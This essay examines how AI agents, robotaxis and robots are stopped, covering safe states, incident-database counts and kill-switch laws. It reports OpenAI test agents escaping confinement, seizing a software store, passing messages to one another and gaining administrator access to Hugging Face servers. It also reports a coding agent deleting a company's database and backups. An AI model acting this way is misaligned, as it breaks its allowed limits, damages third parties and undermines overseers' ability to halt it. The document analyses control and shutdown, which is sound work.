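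The last step is to decide when to restart. Aviation regulators have a good procedure for this. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019 without setting a return date. Perez notes that the agency lifted the order only after it had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again.

OpenAI restarted much faster in July 2026. On 5 July, it found that agents in a security test had taken over the shared software store meant to give them access to approved packages. The company took the store offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. It then blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed security testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

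The staff had repaired the route the agents had used, but the agents were still inclined to look for another. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders did not yet see the significance of the messages agents were leaving for one another. It would have been better to restart only after the staff had also explained why the agents had attacked the store.

### How Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents

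OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop its agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a security test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of its machines.

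Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

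The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a new alert inside OpenAI led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. Until then, OpenAI could have halted the agents but did not know they were attacking anyone, and Hugging Face, which knew about the attack, could only shut them out of its own systems.

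OpenAI's own shutdown took more than a week. On 20 July, it stopped the active runs of the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model in the attack. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had still been running with little traffic. OpenAI had overlooked this version on its own computers for six days, so a customer using agents from several suppliers should expect to overlook some too.

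### Thirty minutes, nine seconds

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. When an automated monitor raises a serious alarm, it pages the responders, who can end the activity at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes the human response fail-closed, because unresolved doubt leads to a pause. The responders on 27 June had found real and unexpected behaviour, so if this rule had been in place, they should have paused the run.

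OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but people also received the June alert and let the run continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than paging the team sooner.

How much an agent can do before a stop takes effect depends on its speed and on the delay:

actions before the stop = actions per second × seconds of delay

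An agent that takes five actions a second will take 100 in 20 seconds and 9,000 in half an hour. OpenAI also aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something. If both periods ran their full length, the agent could take 18,000 actions in that hour.

An emergency stop that took an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took most of a day to spread, but too slow to help PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in nine seconds, as Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports.

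An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) explains that the cloud provider, Railway, let one request erase a storage volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent deleted our production database* (2026). No emergency stop would have prevented the deletion, since even a person watching the screen would have had to object before the agent sent that one command.

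In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examine AI developers' internal use of coding agents and likewise find that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid control ineffective. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act.

Irreversible actions therefore need limits before anything goes wrong. If one in 1,000 of the agent's actions permanently deletes something, the agent will make nine deletions in half an hour. If the controlling program holds every deletion for two hours before carrying it out, a stop within an hour can cancel them all, as long as it also clears the queue. The holding period has to be longer than the time people need to notice the problem, decide and act.

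A rate limit helps when the damage comes from many small actions, as it did in Yue's inbox. An agent limited to five deletions a minute can delete at most 150 emails in half an hour. A rate limit would not have saved PocketOS, which needed backups that the agent's credentials could not reach. Rollback, which restores an earlier version, works well for files and databases but cannot recall an email or a disclosed secret. The only protection in those cases is to hold the action or ask for approval before it happens.

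A two-hour delay on deletions will rarely bother a programmer, but the same delay on refunds will annoy customers, so a company has to choose which actions to delay. Faster stops would allow shorter delays. OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond, and Axios reports that OpenAI aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. False alarms would halt more harmless work if stops were automatic, though a company can usually rerun an interrupted test.

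Someone also needs clear authority to order a stop. Carlucci and colleagues examined developers' published safety frameworks and related documents, which provide for pausing or restricting a model. They found no named person or body with the power to do so, although they found a named role with authority to expand a model's use. Companies may have assigned the power to pause a model without disclosing who holds it. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an activity and who approves restarting it.

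### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and agents

Perez compares agents with three older technologies and argues that each calls for a different kind of stop:

| Kind of stop | Who can stop it | What makes stopping difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalator | Anyone nearby | People may not press the button, or may press it for no reason |
| Process plant | Trained operators, regulators and courts | An abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a toxic leak |
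| Railway | Passengers, drivers and controllers, each in part | Stopping one train affects the others on the line |
| AI agent | Developer, customer and infrastructure operator, each in part | A halt in one place may leave the agent active elsewhere, and the agent may work around it |

Perez acknowledges that real cases can combine several kinds, and some agents are hardly more complicated than an escalator. Yue's agent ran on one computer and she could see the damage as it happened, so a stop button on her phone would have been enough.

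A process plant is a good comparison for agents that control physical equipment, and a fair one for agents partway through making payments. Operators shut a plant down in a fixed order because the materials inside stay hot and under pressure when the power goes off. Most software is easier to stop safely because it has no such physical hazard, and programmers can design many database changes to happen either completely or not at all. An agent that only edits files whose earlier versions are saved can usually stop at any moment.

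After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could divide authority the same way for agents whose sudden halt would be costly, since the clerk who notices a strange payment seldom understands the whole system.

The attack on Hugging Face resembles the railway problem most closely, because the people who saw the danger had to warn the people who could remove it. Under an 1898 British rule book that Perez examined, crews warned oncoming trains with small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who heard one had to stop, then go forward cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. The comparison fails because railway staff know which trains are on their line and follow a common rule book, while Hugging Face did not know whose agents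 were in its servers or whom to call.

According to Perez, agents are different because they can act against the stop itself, whereas a train resists only through its momentum. Perez cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that this now happens outside the laboratory, but it is better evidence that agents can break out of confinement. The agents involved got past barriers to solve the test problems OpenAI had set them, which is different from fighting an order to halt. OpenAI's difficulties in July came mostly from a late decision, a hasty restart, and keys and copies that its staff had missed.

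## Safe states when stopping is dangerous

A driverless car that stops still takes up part of the road and may have people inside, unlike an agent that only edits files.

A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing serious harm. A car parked in a garage is in a safe state, but one stopped in the middle lane of a freeway is not, because a truck may hit it. A car stopped across the exit of a fire station is also not in a safe state, because it could delay fire engines on their way to people in a burning building a mile away.

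Whether a place is safe to stop in also depends on the time and on what others are doing. A street that is empty at 3 a.m. may be full of children walking to school five hours later, and the shoulder of a road is a good place to stop until an ambulance needs it to get past a traffic jam. Engineers therefore can't define a safe state by describing the machine alone.

### The "minimal risk condition"

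Driving standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't finish a trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite the name, the risk need not be minimal. The definition also covers only crash risk, so it leaves out other harms, such as a stopped car delaying a fire engine.

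*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) sorts minimal risk conditions into parking outside the traffic lanes and stopping in the car's path, and notes that the standard definition has no test for whether either is acceptable in a given situation. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives examples of how much the acceptable response can vary. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop at once.

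Stanford CIS (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which the condition must be reasonable for that vehicle in those surroundings, regardless of what its software can do. A driverless car that stops in a live lane beside a wide, empty shoulder would fail this test even if it behaved exactly as designed.

Draft United Nations rules on automated driving now use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker claim. In an April 2026 comment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE noted that the draft did not require companies to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place. A company could therefore count a car stranded on a freeway as a success.

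### Machines that have to keep going

If a machine can't safely stop where it is, it has to keep working after something breaks until it reaches a safe state. Engineers call this fail-operational design. The machine can provide reduced service during that time, as long as it can still reach the safe state.

How long a fail-operational system must keep working after a fault depends on how far away the safe state is. An airliner over an ocean may need hours. A car travelling at 108 km/h that takes ten seconds to cross two lanes covers 300 metres before it starts to slow down. It needs power, steering, brakes and a view of the lanes beside it for those ten seconds and the braking afterwards. However many backup parts it has, the car is not fail-operational if one fault can disable both the main steering and its backup, or if it needs a connection to the company's servers to pull over.

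All this costs money, so designers understandably prefer a machine that can just stop.

### Stop, pull over or drive on

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop in lane | The car can't see well enough to move, or a person may be under it | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance |
| Pull over | The car can still steer and see, and there is room at the side | It hits or drags someone it hasn't detected |
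| Drive on to a better place | The fault is minor, or the car is in a tunnel or on a railway crossing | The fault gets worse, or the car enters somewhere it shouldn't |

Whether a car should stop where it is or pull over depends on which is riskier. The risk of stopping is roughly the chance of being hit each minute multiplied by the number of minutes until help arrives. Most of the risk of pulling over falls within a few seconds.

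Suppose, with invented figures, that a car stopped in a freeway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and help takes 30 minutes. Its chance of being hit before help arrives is about 3%. If pulling over with a damaged sensor has a 0.5% chance of causing a crash, the car should pull over. On a quiet street where the chance of being hit is 1 in 100,000 a minute, waiting for help carries a risk of only 0.03%, so the car should stay put.

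If the car has just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, the chance that moving will injure someone is far above 1 in 200, perhaps 1 in 2, and the car should stay put even on the freeway. An ISO standard (2024) sets out principles for deciding between such manoeuvres, but even a good rule can lead to a terrible choice if the car's information about its situation is wrong.

### The car that pulled over

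On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from the investigation reports Cruise commissioned.

The car's sensors detected something in its lane, and it braked hard but too late. It hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped less than two seconds later. It then moved again, and the incident is known mainly for that movement rather than for the late braking.

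The collision detector recorded a side impact, so the car tried to get out of traffic. A twentieth of a second after stopping, it began to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Her body held back one wheel, which made it spin. A software check for mechanical faults did not detect her, but it registered the spinning wheel as a fault and slowed the car to a halt. This limited her injuries, because the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

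Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the engineering consultancy Exponent found the car was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and its own position on the road. Exponent identified no broken hardware or software. A spare computer running the same program would probably have made the same errors, so fail-operational design alone would not have helped her.

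Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. A ten-second wait would probably have been enough here, and would have delayed other drivers by ten seconds. Exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing, are rare enough for waiting to be the default.

Koopman suggests that designers might have been so eager to clear the lane because robotaxis had been stalling in San Francisco traffic, which angered the city. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that officials documented dozens of unexpected stops in the months before August 2023. If that pressure did shape the design, the effort to prevent unnecessary stops helped produce a car that was too quick to move.

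A person trapped under a wheel is still in danger after the vehicle stops. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did, although the remote staff knew that a pedestrian was hurt.

### The cars that waited

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

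The cars generally recognised the dark traffic lights correctly. The problem was that when a car was uncertain, it sent a request and waited at the junction for an answer. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and the answers slowed down. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the jam. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and had the cars park or return to their depots.

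A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars wait a few seconds. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, the last of which will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Each car abstained sensibly, as the pharmacy assistant did earlier, but too few people are available to take the referrals.

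In a filing to California regulators the following month, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo cautions that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it doesn't measure how many cars were stuck at dark signals.

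The high share of cars that drove on shows that most could still drive, so the long waits came more from the procedure and the traffic than from broken machinery. The design therefore remains a concern. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved a car themselves. Its representative had earlier told regulators that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

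Waymo now has an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and can mark a whole area as blacked out so that its cars request human checks less often. A person is then less likely to correct a car that misjudges a junction, and marking an area by mistake would affect every car in it. The trade-off seems right for dark traffic lights, given the 7,000 successful crossings, but it would need much more evidence at a junction where trams or trains also cross.

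### A hundred cars in Wuhan

The next mass stoppage began on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, when robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the internet company Baidu, started to halt across the city. Caixin Global (2026) puts the start at 8:57 p.m., and a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries, though other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars.

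For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. He could open the door but stayed inside because of passing traffic, and his 20-minute trip took almost two hours. Another rider's screen displayed a message that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.

By September, Baidu still had not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's systems than suffered a fault in their driving software.

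If Zhu is right, the cars detected a real problem and responded poorly. Losing the connection is a good reason for a car to end its trip, but these cars had working brakes, steering and sensors, so they could have left the traffic lanes before stopping. The ring-road passenger's account supports this, because his car did pull off the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded.

Six weeks earlier, draft Chinese rules had described the better response for cars that still have a human driver on standby. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the system would have to carry out a strategy that could move the car out of the way of traffic before stopping it, according to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

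### When every car makes the same stop

Stopping a whole fleet of cars can be dangerous even if stopping any one of them would be harmless. In a fleet of 1,000, about the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan, each car might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If the stops are independent, about one car stops every hour, and the chance that 100 stop in the same hour is practically zero.

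Now suppose that all the stops come from a server that fails once every 1,000 hours. The average is still one stop per hour, but no car stops for about six weeks, and then all 1,000 stop at once. Readers of a safety report that gave only the average could not tell the two fleets apart.

The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. On a road with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but two side by side block that direction. Stanford CIS noted in its commentary on the San Francisco power cut that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might therefore have to free them in a particular order, and a system that treats every car as independent cannot work out that order.

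Recovery also slows when many cars stop at once. If a company has 20 crews and each takes half an hour to move a car, it can clear one car in 30 minutes, 100 cars in two and a half hours and 1,000 cars in 25 hours. The crews also have to travel through the jam the cars have caused. Shanghai now requires operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The rule is reasonable for one car, but operators are unlikely to keep enough crews to meet it for a whole fleet.

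Shared causes of stopping are common because robotaxis rely on the same servers, maps, software updates and remote staff. A disaster is also a shared cause, and it is the worst time for cars to block roads. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of cars freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, so designers should assume that a car may lose the traffic lights and contact with its remote helper at the same time.

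The best protection is for each car to be able to reach the kerb using only its onboard systems. A company can also update its software in batches, so that a bad update stops 50 cars rather than 1,000, and return cars to their depots in waves, as Waymo did. Someone has to monitor the whole fleet, because a "stop if in doubt" rule can seem right for each car but block a city centre when many cars stop at once.

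Making cars more willing to drive on is a less certain remedy, because driving on can be a shared mistake too.

### Driving on into a closed road

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic, as Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also reports. The DMV called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

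The cars evidently failed to treat a closed road as closed. Once a car is among the cones, it can either stop in the way of workers and heavy equipment or drive past them, and neither is a good response. The safe choice was to stay out, so the detector had to recognise the closure from far enough away for the car to change lanes or leave the freeway, just as the car heading for a wall in the earlier example had to brake in time.

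Waymo had already paused freeway rides and taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but those steps were not enough. After the November order, it stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept running on ordinary streets. This is graceful degradation applied to a whole company, because its cars avoid the roads where this error is most dangerous and riders can still get home, only more slowly.

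### What the injury record leaves out

Waymo's overall record is much better than these incidents might suggest. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but a difference this large is a strong reason to want the cars on the road. It is also some evidence that the cars don't regularly cause injuries by halting in traffic, since many of those crashes should appear in the count.

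However, an injury-crash rate misses most of the harm that a bad stop can do. It doesn't include the delay to an ambulance held up by a blocked junction. The freeway incidents would not have changed the rate, even though the cars were driving where people were working, because Waymo says they caused no injuries or collisions. The rate also counts one injury crash whether a car stays still after hitting someone or drags her 20 feet.

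A rate per mile is also a poor guide to rare events that involve a whole fleet. Even 270 million miles may include only one or two power cuts on the scale of San Francisco's, and the next could coincide with an earthquake. Because the rate is an average over many kinds of road, it can't show whether the cars were safe around freeway construction.

Better measures would include how long cars block traffic lanes, how many emergency vehicles they delay and how many people are hurt after a car's first stop. California already collects part of this data, defining a stoppage as a halt of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without help. Waymo first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential, then published them voluntarily, but it still claims confidentiality for its regular reports.

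### Robots that are holding something

A robot arm holding nothing can usually freeze safely. If it is holding a pan of boiling water over a worker, freezing may be safe for a minute but not for an hour, and cutting the power may be the worst option. Industrial stop categories, described earlier, distinguish between freezing and cutting the power. A robot lifting a patient out of bed has to finish the lift or lower the patient, so it needs enough reserve power for either.

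Designers can make some safe states automatic. A gripper that closes by spring and needs power to open will keep hold of its load in a power failure, much as a railway brake comes on when the air escapes, but it will also keep hold of a trapped hand. A two-legged robot has a harder problem because it needs its motors to stay upright. If it loses power on a staircase, it falls, so "off" is a safe state only when it is already sitting or lying down.

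The robot also needs an accurate record of what it is holding. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, uses the example of a cup to point out that a gripper can close without securing an object. A robot that wrongly records its hand as empty might swing its arm back to a resting position with somebody's arm in the way. Similarly, the Cruise car moved off without an accurate record of what it had hit.

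### People who were counting on the service

A stop can also harm people by taking away something they need. When Waymo suspended rides during the power cut, most customers could presumably find another way home or stay where they were. A blind person who relied on the cars, or a nurse finishing a shift after the last bus, would have had fewer choices. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was unavailable for about four months and returned first in the outer districts, so regular customers in the centre waited longer.

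Stopping software can also be dangerous. Businesses that built products on Claude Fable 5 lost access to the model for more than two weeks in June 2026. A person who talks to a chatbot every night during a serious illness may be cut off mid-sentence.

Operators can reduce this harm by refusing new work before they interrupt work under way. Suppose a robotaxi company discovers a fault that injures someone once in every 100,000 trips, while 500 trips are in progress. Letting all 500 finish carries about a 1 in 200 chance of an injury. Putting 500 people out at the roadside on a winter night could easily be worse. If the fault is in the brakes and injures someone once in every 100 trips, finishing all 500 would injure about five people, so the cars should pull over at the first safe place.

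The company still has to get those 500 people home. It can send human drivers or pay for taxis, and it should first contact the passengers who can't easily walk. It has to make these arrangements before a fault occurs, because when it stops the whole fleet, 500 people will call its support line at once.

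## How often harmful systems are stopped, and what the law requires

Perez tried to count how often people stop harmful AI systems, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Single cases such as the emptied inbox and the stalled robotaxis can't show how often this happens.

### What stopped 241 systems

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

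In 972 of those (80%), nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, it was usually an institution that did so:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

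In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because it had begun producing racist posts. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

Perez also asked why nothing had stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone had a stop available and didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but absent. Perez classified 506 of these as legal gaps, where the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and 126 as technical gaps, where somebody would have had to build the technology.

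COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, illustrates a legal gap. It influenced bail and sentencing in parts of the United States for years, although critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Any court could have stopped using it, but the courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and neither did anyone else. A 2016 Tesla crash illustrates a technical gap, because no order could have helped the driver in the seconds before it. The car was on Autopilot and drove under a white truck that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky.

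The balance between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on the kind of harm and the kind of system:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal gap | Technical gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Tools that only produce an output | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 |
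| Agents | 5 | 30 |

The last row is the most relevant to agents such as the invoice assistant, but only six of its 30 technical gaps involve software agents. Perez also counts driverless cars and patrolling robots as agents, and 23 of the gaps involve vehicles or robots. Among the physical harms, 18 of the 51 technical gaps involve chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

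Agents were also stopped more often than tools that only produce an output, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez does not claim to know why. One likely reason is that driverless cars, unlike chatbots, need permits, which an agency can suspend, as California did with the robotaxi company Pony.ai in 2021.

### How far to trust the count

The 80% figure covers only reported harms, so it omits occasions when an AI system started to go wrong but nobody reported it. If, besides the 1,213 recorded incidents, there were 3,000 others in which someone stopped the system so early that the incident went unreported, the true share of stopped systems would be 77%, not 20%. The database includes near-harms, but incidents are less likely to be recorded when someone stops the system before it causes harm.

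The missing successes probably also distort the comparison between institutional and technical stops. A technical cut-off can work in milliseconds, before there is anything to report, while a court or agency usually acts after a harm has become public. A database of public harms therefore tends to record institutional stops and miss technical ones.

The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, and Perez recorded no stop. But Perez did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

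The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because "nothing" was so often the answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement and that the models got a little under half of the way from there to perfect agreement. They agreed less often on whether a stop had been feasible (60%, with a kappa of 0.32). Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder cases, and changed the coding in five.

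Even so, the high share of unstopped systems within the database appears reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% involved a system that was not stopped. Perez counted the remaining doubtful cases as stops, and counting them the other way would raise the overall share of unstopped systems to about 86%.

The split between legal and technical gaps is much less certain. Perez's rules classify all harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), as a legal gap. Perez reasons that victims mainly lack a right to removal that works across borders. But platforms also can't reliably screen out such content in advance, as Perez acknowledges, and that is a technical limit.

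Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal gaps. Perez tested only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and found that the legal share would fall from 80% to 77% if those cases were excluded, or to 68% if they were counted as technical. Excluding all 331 would leave 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, a legal share of 58%. Counting all 331 as technical would cut the legal share to 28%. The headline finding therefore depends on a defensible but disputable choice about deepfakes.

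The choice matters less for agents and physical harm, where few of the gaps were legal. However, Perez had not planned that breakdown in advance, and the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

### Who has to provide a stop

Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined contain a binding requirement to stop anything. The best known is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name. Providers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and deciding what counts as one is most of the difficulty in stopping a driverless car.

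Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. A provider may achieve this through backup or fail-safe plans, but does not have to. Under Article 26(5), deployers, the organisations that use a system, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

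None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. National Law Review reports that the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. For AI embedded in products, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028. Both dates apply to deployers as well as providers.

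Factory robots will mostly fall under other rules. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the amendment stops the AI Act from applying directly to machinery and lets the European Commission add AI requirements under existing machinery law. The invoice assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the company could legally run it without a stop button.

The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the Article 14 stop button itself. A national authority that finds a dangerous system can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, but this procedure is clearly meant for defective products rather than runaway software. The authority can set a short deadline, but it can also allow the operator up to 15 working days, in which time an agent that takes five actions a second would take about nine million.

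Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that has no way to carry it out. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, did not fill this gap.

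In the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require both the means to stop an AI system and someone with the power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

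The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an order to shut it down, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A company that defied the Secretary's order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

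The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. This could be a serious gap, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. A court might decide that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped the test environment, since the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. But a company should not be able to keep the agents running while it argues that the exclusion applies.

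Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill has not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill's shutdown powers enacted in the weeks before the next Congress takes over.

American state laws mostly require companies to report problems. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Neither law lets the official who receives the report stop the model. Twelve states require companion chatbots to direct users who mention suicide to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end the conversation. A California proposal that did not become law would have silenced the chatbot after a second sign of crisis within 72 hours until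 a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

| Law | Status | Does it require a stop to exist? | Who may use or order it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, in high-risk systems | The person assigned to oversee the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Same dates | No, backup and fail-safe plans are optional | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Same dates | No, but it requires deployers to suspend use | The deployer |
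| Korea's emergency shutdown | In force | No, the minister may only recommend one | The head of any central agency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Yes, for the largest developers | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | Nobody |

Perez found no law in force that specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model and its records after a stop order, which would help investigators, but it sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez proposes that stop orders expire after a short period unless the authority again shows they are necessary, and that each order specify what must change before the system can return.

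### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

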